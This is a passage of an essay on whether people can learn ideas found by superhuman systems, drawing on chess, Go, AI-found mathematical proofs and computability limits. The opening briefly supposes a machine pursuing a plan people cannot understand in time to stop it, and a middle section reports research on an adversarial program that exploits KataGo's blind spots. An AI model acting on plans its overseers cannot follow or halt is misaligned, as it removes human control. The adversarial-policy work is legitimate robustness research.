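The air conditioner example shows that a gap in knowledge can be dangerous, but not that some ideas are beyond any human. The eleventh-century reader had the same kind of brain as a modern engineer and could have learned the physics from a patient teacher in a few years. Deutsch can accept everything Yudkowsky says here, because a person can fail to understand a machine's plan in time to stop it even if people could in principle understand all of it.

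### Wolpert and Wolfram

In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) goes further than the mysterians. A single-celled paramecium can't even conceive of a question, let alone answer ours. Wolpert asks whether we are in a similar position, unable to imagine certain answers or even the kind of thing we are missing.

Wolpert calls human language "horribly limited", though people usually praise its power. He worries that mathematics has the same limits because people ultimately put it into language. All of our mathematics and science is expressed in finite strings of symbols. He also doubts that tools such as writing give us new kinds of ability, the point on which Boudry and colleagues are most optimistic.

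Finite strings can't single out everything. Most real numbers, for example, have no finite description of their own, just as most have no program that produces their digits. But a neural network on a digital computer also works entirely with finite strings, so if they limit human thought, they limit the network too. Wolpert's worry is a reason to think that reality may exceed human thought, but it gives no reason to think that today's kind of AI could reach the parts we can't.

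The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram takes almost the opposite view. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he proposed the principle of computational equivalence, that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. A brain, a storm and a suitable grid of cells would all be equally sophisticated, and no process would be more so.

One of Wolfram's examples, Rule 30, starts from a row with a single 1 and 0s on either side. Each cell in the next row depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the cell above and its right neighbour are both 0, the new cell is the same as the left neighbour. Otherwise it is the opposite of the left neighbour. The first rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The digits down the middle begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and show no obvious pattern however long we continue. Wolfram thinks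 that in general nobody can find out what such a process will do much faster than by running it.

The principle is a conjecture, and it helps both sides. If it is true, no machine will ever belong to a higher class of computation than humans do, which agrees with Deutsch's first step. But storms belong to the same class and don't understand anything, so we can infer very little about understanding from membership in it. The millionth digit in the center column of Rule 30 may have no explanation shorter than its calculation. A faster machine would get the digit sooner without understanding it any better.

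### What each side would predict

Deutsch would predict that people can learn any idea a machine has, given enough time, enough memory and a good explanation. If they failed, he would expect that they lacked one of these or weren't motivated enough. He told Patel that an acquaintance, Brett Hall, would like to speak Mandarin and could learn it, but never will because he doesn't want to go through the process.

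McGinn would predict that consciousness will remain mysterious however many people and tools we apply to it. Boudry and colleagues would expect progress to become slower and more expensive, with more and more people each understanding a smaller part. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would expect advanced machines to produce designs that work even though the best human experts can't say why, and to do so more often as they improve.

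A teaching experiment could help distinguish these views. Experts would study a method that a machine has found and people don't understand, taking as long as they like and using notes and the machine as a tutor. They would then face new problems without the machine or a time limit. Chess researchers have tried a small version of this with concepts from the program AlphaZero. If the experts nearly match the machine given enough time, the machine's advantage was mostly speed. If they stop improving well below its level after years of study, either the explanation is too large for them or they are missing a concept.

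Deutsch could still say that the experts needed longer, since he doesn't think any experiment could refute him. But he would then have to estimate how much longer. If his estimate were 700 years, he and Bostrom would make the same predictions about everyone now alive.

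## What people have learned from systems stronger than they are

Deutsch expects that people can learn any idea a machine has, while his critics expect that people will sometimes get stuck. Games and mathematics offer some evidence. Chess and Go programs have been stronger than the best human players for years, and in 2026 language models began to settle mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

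A person can *check* that a machine's result is correct, *use* it on new cases without the machine's help, or *produce* other results like it. A pupil who reads the quadratic formula can check an answer by putting it back into the equation, and she can soon use the formula on new equations. Producing a similar result would mean, for example, finding a formula for cubic equations, which took mathematicians many more centuries. A beginner who plays chess well only by following an engine's code can't do any of these things.

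### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to imitate. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach those ideas to four top grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

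To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many continuations and ends up with one best line of play and many worse ones. At each position along a line, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, one per unit. Schut and colleagues represent a concept by another list, *v*, which sets how much each unit counts. To score a position, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. They looked for a *v* that scores the best line at least as high as a worse line after every move:

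minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every move *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after *t* moves of the best line and the worse line, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to 0, so the concept depends on only a few units.

Suppose a layer has three units, with values of (2, 5, 1) in the best line and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one. Either the higher second value or the lower third value could distinguish the best line. One move later the values are (4, 3, 6) and (1, 2, 5). The third value is now higher in the best line, so a low third value can't be the explanation, but the list (0, 1, 0), which counts only the second unit, fits both moves. Schut and colleagues searched layers with 16,384 units each.

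Many of the lists the researchers found stood for familiar ideas or worked in only one position, so they applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples. To test this, they took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second filter kept concepts that matched patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games. It removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, leaving about 17 in every 1,000 of the original candidates.

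The grandmasters first tried four puzzles based on each concept. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
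| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the teaching and 47 percent afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5 and retreats to e3 when Black attacks it with a pawn. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two afterwards.

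This experiment tested whether the grandmasters could use the concepts to find moves in positions they hadn't seen, but not whether they could produce new concepts of this kind. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them.

The evidence for use is also weaker than it first appears. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much an average varies by chance) of 0.12. But they also report that scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each change is a whole number of puzzles, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but with only four players it's worth taking seriously.

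The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who did both sets of puzzles without the teaching in between. Schut and colleagues did have a comparison for the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it matters less for top players, who look for non-obvious ideas all the time.

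The concepts had already passed a test of teachability, so the scores don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They also can't settle the dispute between Deutsch and his critics. The grandmasters had limited time and couldn't try other moves against AlphaZero, so they may only have needed more time to solve the puzzles they still got wrong.

### Professional Go since 2016

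Go players had years to learn from machines. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs appeared over the next year or so. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

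Researchers scored professional players' moves with KataGo, a superhuman Go program that anyone can download. If KataGo's best move gave a 60 percent chance of winning and the player's move gave 57 percent, the player's move scored 100 − (60 − 57) = 97. By this measure, professional play hardly improved for 66 years, then improved sharply after 2016.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move at which each game departed from every earlier game in their records. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a novelty score, so a game that first departed at move 10 scored 50. The scores jumped after the superhuman programs arrived, even though they should fall as the records grow and new sequences become harder to find.

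Professionals' new moves also got better. Before 2016, the first move that departed from earlier games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse.

Memorising what the programs played does not seem to explain the improvement alone. Players also improved on moves that differ from KataGo's choice, which make up about 60 percent of the total. They improved between moves 21 and 50, by which time almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. They also improved on moves made right after the opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendation, where a memorised sequence would be useless.

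This is good evidence that people can use what they learn from stronger systems, and it is on a larger scale than the chess experiment. It is also some evidence that people can produce good new moves themselves. When Shin and colleagues looked only at new moves that differed from KataGo's choice, these still came earlier in the game than before. But producing a good new opening move is a small achievement compared with producing a whole new style of play.

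Using KataGo as the judge may exaggerate the improvement. People who train with Go programs may pick up the programs' style of play, which KataGo may rate more highly than another strong program would. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether the programs caused the change. All professionals could start learning from them at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group. Still, professionals had improved little over the previous 66 years, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if something else had made them improve just then.

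### An amateur beats a superhuman program

People have also learned how to beat the superhuman Go program KataGo from a much weaker program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes this second program, which was trained only to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

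The first version of the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points under the rules in force. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another version, which led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that the researchers estimate is much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

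The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, yet those amateurs beat the attacker because they aren't fooled by the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, studied records of the attacker's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent.

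KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such a ring. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that examined only 32 positions per move. But after more training, the attacker beat the same network in 47 percent of 400 games, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three further kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

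Pelrine could use the strategy, and other players soon repeated his success against several programs. Players had trained with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. This suggests that people can easily learn some machine discoveries that they would struggle to make themselves.

Pelrine's win over KataGo also shows why the word "stronger" needs to be used carefully. KataGo is better than any human by the usual measure of results against ordinary opponents, but a person with one good idea can beat it. Pelrine won without learning to play better Go than KataGo in general.

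### Proofs that mathematicians have used

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can do the checking. It takes a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose a theorem is about sets in which no number divides another, but whoever writes it out forgets to exclude a number dividing itself. Every number divides itself, so only the empty set qualifies, and Lean will accept a proof that doesn't solve the original problem.

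Erdős problem 1196 is about *primitive* sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind thousands of questions, posed it with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi in 1966. The numbers from 100 to 199 form a primitive set, because twice the smallest is already more than the largest. Each number *n* in a set contributes 1/(*n* ln *n*) to a total, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 to 199 the total is about 0.14. The conjecture is that if every number in a primitive set is at least *x*, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows.

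Liam Price gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced a proof. Heise online's *Creative solution* reports that he told Scientific American he didn't even know what the problem was. Lean has since verified the proof. If nothing more had happened, the proof would have been checked without being understood, and Price would be in much the same position as Searle in his room.

But specialists then analyzed the proof in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), which set out to "digest and document" it together with related work. Their method uses a random walk from larger numbers to smaller ones. At each step, the walk divides the current number *n* by one of its prime-power divisors, choosing each power of a prime *p* with probability ln *p*/ln *n*. From 12, the walk can divide by 2, 4 or 3, so it goes to 6 or 3 with probability ln 2/ln 12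 (28 percent) each, and to 4 with probability ln 3/ln 12 (44 percent).

Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. Its chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the walk starts from suitably chosen, extremely large numbers, its chance of visiting a large number *n* is close to 1/(*n* ln *n*). These chances add up to almost exactly the total in the conjecture, so that total can't be much more than 1.

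A reader who follows this outline has understood the main idea, though the full proof also has to control the errors wherever the outline uses "close to". The specialists also used the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966, Erdős problem 1217, and to give a short proof of another conjecture about primitive sets, which had taken one of them, Jared Lichtman, four years to prove.

Mathematicians have checked this result and used it, but it is less clear whether they could have produced it. They had the ingredients for decades, and Alexeev and colleagues think researchers had overlooked the method since a paper by Erdős in 1935. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Nature that a year earlier people had thought language models might never go beyond their training data. The weights in this walk are standard in number theory, so GPT-5.4 Pro's training data would have included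 them, but apparently not this way of using them.

Erdős's unit distance problem has a similar history. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, at most five of the six pairs can be, which we get by joining two equilateral triangles along a side. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and reports that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

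To improve a result, mathematicians have to know which parts of it matter and which they can change. Improving a result is stronger evidence of understanding than checking it successfully, and it comes close to producing a similar one themselves. But they started from the machine's example, like a chess player who improves on a published opening.

### Proofs that still need checking or digesting

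More recent results have had less time to reach mathematicians. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten more in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each solving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people wrote up the arguments with help from the model that found them, and the model then translated them into formal proofs. The proof checker Lean accepted the formal proofs, which is strong evidence that they are correct, but specialists can show that the ideas are useful elsewhere only by using them there.

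The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Without that number we can't tell how reliably the model produces such results, though this doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are right.

A proof that nobody has formalised remains unverified until an expert has read it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its attempts at ten research problems set by leading specialists was hard to establish without expert review. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts at once. If a specialist needed only ten hours for each, reading them all would take more than three and a half years of full-time work. Mathematicians can't have understood more than a small share of them yet.

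The most famous claim is from September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem (Willison, 2026). The problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth or can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The institute waits at least two years after publication for mathematicians to find mistakes, so this result can't have passed that test yet.

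People may learn little even from a correct proof. The mathematician David Bessis argues, according to Physics World, that people can't always follow proofs that Lean can verify, and that mathematics then loses the insight that proofs usually bring. This doesn't always happen, since the proof of Problem 1196 passed Lean and also gave specialists a new method. But the specialists had to digest the proof themselves, and the method turned out to be short. They would have learned much less from a proof like the 200-terabyte one about Pythagorean triples.

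The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the specialists who digested problem 1196, worries about people's ability to produce results of their own. He wrote in September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive effort to solve it first with AI, before the original project has reached its full potential. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would give them fewer chances to learn from one another even if AI produced many proofs.

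## Limits that bind people and machines alike

Some tasks are beyond every program, including the AI systems that have recently solved problems specialists had failed to solve for decades. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever.

### The halting problem

Suppose someone writes a program *H* that takes any program and any input, and always correctly determines whether that program would stop on that input. We can then write another program, *D*, that takes the text of a program and uses *H* to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. *D* loops forever if *H* outputs "stops", and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever".

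Now we give *D* its own text. If *H* answers that *D* stops, *D* runs forever. If *H* answers that *D* runs forever, *D* stops. *H* is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

This proof holds whether *H* is a neural network with a quadrillion weights or a rulebook for a clerk. A person could escape its limit only by using an insight that no rules capture, and Lucas and Penrose believed people have such insight.

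The proof rules out a single method that is right about *every* program. For any one program, either a method that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" gives the right answer. Similarly, for any list of a million programs, some table of a million answers is correct. It is difficult to find out which table that is, but the theorem does not limit how many of these cases a person or a machine can settle.

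Similar reasoning applies to chatbots' "hallucinations", the false statements they present as facts. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proves that a language model must get some questions wrong if the questions can be about any computable function. A person who answered every question by fixed rules would have to get some wrong too. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't explain mistakes on problems a model is computationally able to solve, which are the ones users mostly complain about. A reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accepts the theorem but disputes its importance.

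### Busy beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a competition. The competition covers all Turing machines with *n* working states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape of 0s. Some of these machines run forever, and *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps any of the others takes before stopping.

With two states, the winner is a machine with these rules, which starts in state A:

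| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | halt |

The number of 1s on the tape after each step is 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and then the machine stops. No two-state machine that stops takes more than six steps, so *S*(2) = 6.

No program can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*, because we could use it to solve the halting problem. We would run any *n*-state machine on an empty tape for *S*(*n*) steps, and if it hadn't stopped by then, it never would. The same test works for a machine that takes input, because we can build a version that starts by writing that input on the tape.

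People have nevertheless found the first five values, which are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Experts were often too pessimistic about the next one. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for *S*(4) seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady, who later proved that *S*(4) is 107, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that *S*(5) is 47,176,870. The online collaboration bbchallenge completed that proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents it.

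In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A clerk who did one step per second without sleeping could run it in about 18 months. The hard part was proving that any five-state machine still running after that many steps will never stop.

There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables of rules for five states. Without duplicates and rules that a machine never reaches, 181,385,789 machines remain. A simple test that ran each machine for up to 130 steps, looking for a halt or a repeating loop, settled almost 97 percent of them. More advanced programs settled nearly all the rest, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of the 13 falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. At a billion steps per second, a computer would need more than 10³⁵ years to reach that pattern one step at a time.

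The proof assistant Coq has checked the whole argument. Most of the contributors had no academic post, and they didn't use AI code completion in the Coq proof.

The sixth value may be much harder to find. A six-state machine nicknamed Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and so on. It stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and on that assumption Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever stops at less than 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million. But nobody has proved that it runs forever, and determining *S*(6) requires settling whether it does.

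The standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether some larger Turing machines halt. One 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in those axioms, known as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, and stops if it finds one. Gödel proved that such axioms can't establish their own consistency, so if they are consistent, nobody can derive the value of *S*(748) from them. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, describes a 372-state machine that runs forever, although Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, can't prove that it does. People and machines could both prove more by adopting stronger axioms, but those axioms would need justification in either case.

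Within these limits, systems can still differ greatly in how many cases they settle. In January 2026, bbchallenge's *BB(6)* (2026) listed 1,314 unsettled six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once. By 30 October, bbchallenge had 608 left and reported that AI had helped much more with six-state machines than with five-state ones. In a related competition for programs written as lists of fractions, Jason Yuen used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that the last 140 unsettled programs of size 21 run forever. bbchallenge calls the resulting value tentative.

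Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, gave Google's Gemini a simulator and the proof checker Lean. Their system runs a machine for five million steps and looks for recurring patterns on the tape. The model then writes a short program that predicts how the lengths of the blocks of symbols will change. To test these predictions, it can start the machine on any tape, including tapes that the machine might not reach in billions of steps.

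For example, a rule for Antihydra based only on observed tapes can predict a block of −1 symbols. Simulating that case shows that the machine stops there. The system found and proved exact rules for 11 machines that, according to Dos Santos and colleagues, nobody had analysed in print before. Nobody knows yet whether any of the 11 stops.

### What NP-hardness assumes

Many problems that a program can solve seem to take far too long. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution whenever the answer is yes. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For example, if someone asks whether a salesman can visit 50 cities in under 3,000 kilometres, we can check a proposed tour by adding up 50 distances.

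A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, though nobody has proved it.

This limit would apply only to methods that give exact answers and stay fast as inputs grow, even in the worst case. It wouldn't rule out a method that is slow only on rare maps, or a fast one whose tours are up to 1 percent too long. For cities on a flat map, fast methods can come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour, although for some other problems even a rough approximation is NP-hard. The limit concerns how running time grows with the size of the input, so it doesn't determine how hard any particular map is.

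If 20 cities lie in a ring, each 10 kilometres from its neighbours, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours, but we can prove without comparing them that going round the ring is the shortest. If we draw a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres around each city, the circles touch but don't overlap. Every tour has to travel at least 5 kilometres into each circle and 5 kilometres out again, so it must be at least 20 × 10 = 200 kilometres long, which is the distance round the ring.

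On most maps, circles alone don't give the exact answer, so programs combine more elaborate bounds with searching. In 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues proved that they had found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip. For a map of about 1.9 million places around the world, researchers have found a tour at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

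People do well at small versions of the travelling salesman problem. In experiments, people who drew tours by eye came within about 1 percent of the shortest length for 10 to 20 points, but their tours for 120 points were about 11 percent too long. A delivery company with 120 stops could therefore cut its mileage noticeably by using a program rather than planning the route by eye, even though the problem is NP-hard.

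Chess can also be played better than any person has played it. Working out who wins on ever larger boards provably takes exponential time in the worst case, but an ordinary board is fixed at 64 squares. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached, while the best engines have ratings above 3500 on computer lists. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a player rated 600 points below an opponent would expect to score about 3 points in 100 games.

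Nobody knows how far these engines are from perfect play. In positions with seven pieces or fewer, where computers have worked out perfect play, some forced wins take more than 500 moves.

NP-hardness applies equally to people and machines. It can even shrink a machine's advantage, because extra speed hardly helps with a problem that requires 2ⁿ steps. But if a good approximation exists, or the cases that matter are easier than the worst ones, a machine can be far better than any person without coming near the limit that NP-hardness sets.

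### Learning human behaviour from data

A more ambitious argument uses complexity theory to set a limit on AI itself. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in careless tests.

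The theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Her data have no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists, since van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thought is computation. She has to find a program *A* of limited size such that, for situations *s* described in *n* bits,

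Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ contains those a person might show in situation *s*. If two of 16 behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 12.5 percent of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε(*n*). This margin may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia's method needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

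The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive samples of inputs and one-bit answers, and are promised that either some short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. An earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling these cases apart is intractable. But if Ingenia had a fast method, we could feed it the samples as if they were human behaviour and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, we would know the first case held. Her method would therefore make an intractable problem tractable, so it can't exist.

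*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) replies that the samples in this proof aren't human behaviour. They can come from almost any process that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. For example, someone choosing a chess move normally follows the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn from people but fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction.

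To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces situations and behaviours with photographs and labels. The same proof would then imply that learning to classify ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, is intractable, although neural networks learned to do this years ago. It would even imply that learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a set level is intractable.

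One possible repair uses the fact that people can run any program with pencil and paper. Human behaviour would then include the outputs of every program, some of which are very hard to learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include the person's written working, and that the task can become unnatural if they don't. Neither a machine nor another person can predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, so this example wouldn't separate people from machines.

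Guerzhoy also points out that a learning method's built-in tendencies may suit the data. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. To repair the theorem, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn, which would be a formidable task.

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would only show a limit on how closely a machine can imitate people, not on how well it can perform. AlphaZero, for example, can win at chess without playing like a person.

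### The fixed cost of a forward pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, derive a computational limit from the number of operations a language model performs for each token. They estimate this number at about *N*² × *d*, where *N* is the number of tokens in the input and *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. In their test, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input, regardless of how hard the question was.

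One paper concludes that if a prompt of *N* tokens contains a task requiring on the order of *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is less than *N*, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, which states that some problems can be solved in, say, *n*³ steps but not in *n*².

This conclusion doesn't follow for short prompts. If *n* is less than *N*, and *N* is no greater than *d*, then *n*³ is less than *N*² × *d*. In Llama-3.2-3B, *d* is 3,072, so a task of *n*³ steps fits within the estimate for every prompt of up to 3,072 tokens. The model may still get the task wrong even though it has enough operations to complete it.

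The hierarchy theorem also doesn't show which problems are hard. Sikka and Sikka use multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square tables of numbers) as an example, because the school method takes *n*³ multiplications. But Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969. Sikka and Sikka also claim that a model can't work out how many strings of *k* tokens it could make from *n* tokens, since there are exponentially many. Listing them would take exponentially long for any person or machine, but counting them is easy. With two tokens and a length of 20, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings.

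A model that writes a chain of thought can do much more work than a single forward pass allows. Llama performs about 6.4 billion operations per token, so 10,000 intermediate tokens would add at least 64 trillion. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with enough intermediate tokens, idealised transformers can solve every problem in P, which includes problems that take *n*³ steps.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit they describe, partly because each token still takes the same amount of computation. But a long calculation can consist of many small steps, as it does on a Turing machine. They also argue that models can't write enough tokens for many hard tasks, and cite Apple's results on the Tower of Hanoi. This is a real practical limit, but it depends on how many tokens the system can use and how it is designed, as Meyerson and colleagues' error-free run of the same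 puzzle shows.

The argument about checking has a similar weakness. Sikka and Sikka consider an agent that must verify that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest, and they count every possible tour because they exclude bounds and shortcuts. With bounds, as in the ring of cities, checking can be quick. An agent can also hand the work to an ordinary program. Dos Santos and colleagues' system, for example, uses Lean to check its proofs. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and they mention combined systems as a way to reduce the problem.

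People have the same difficulty when they have to answer at once. Nobody can multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices at a glance, and a clerk working on paper would need centuries. A language model that can run a program on an ordinary laptop can get the answer in about a second.
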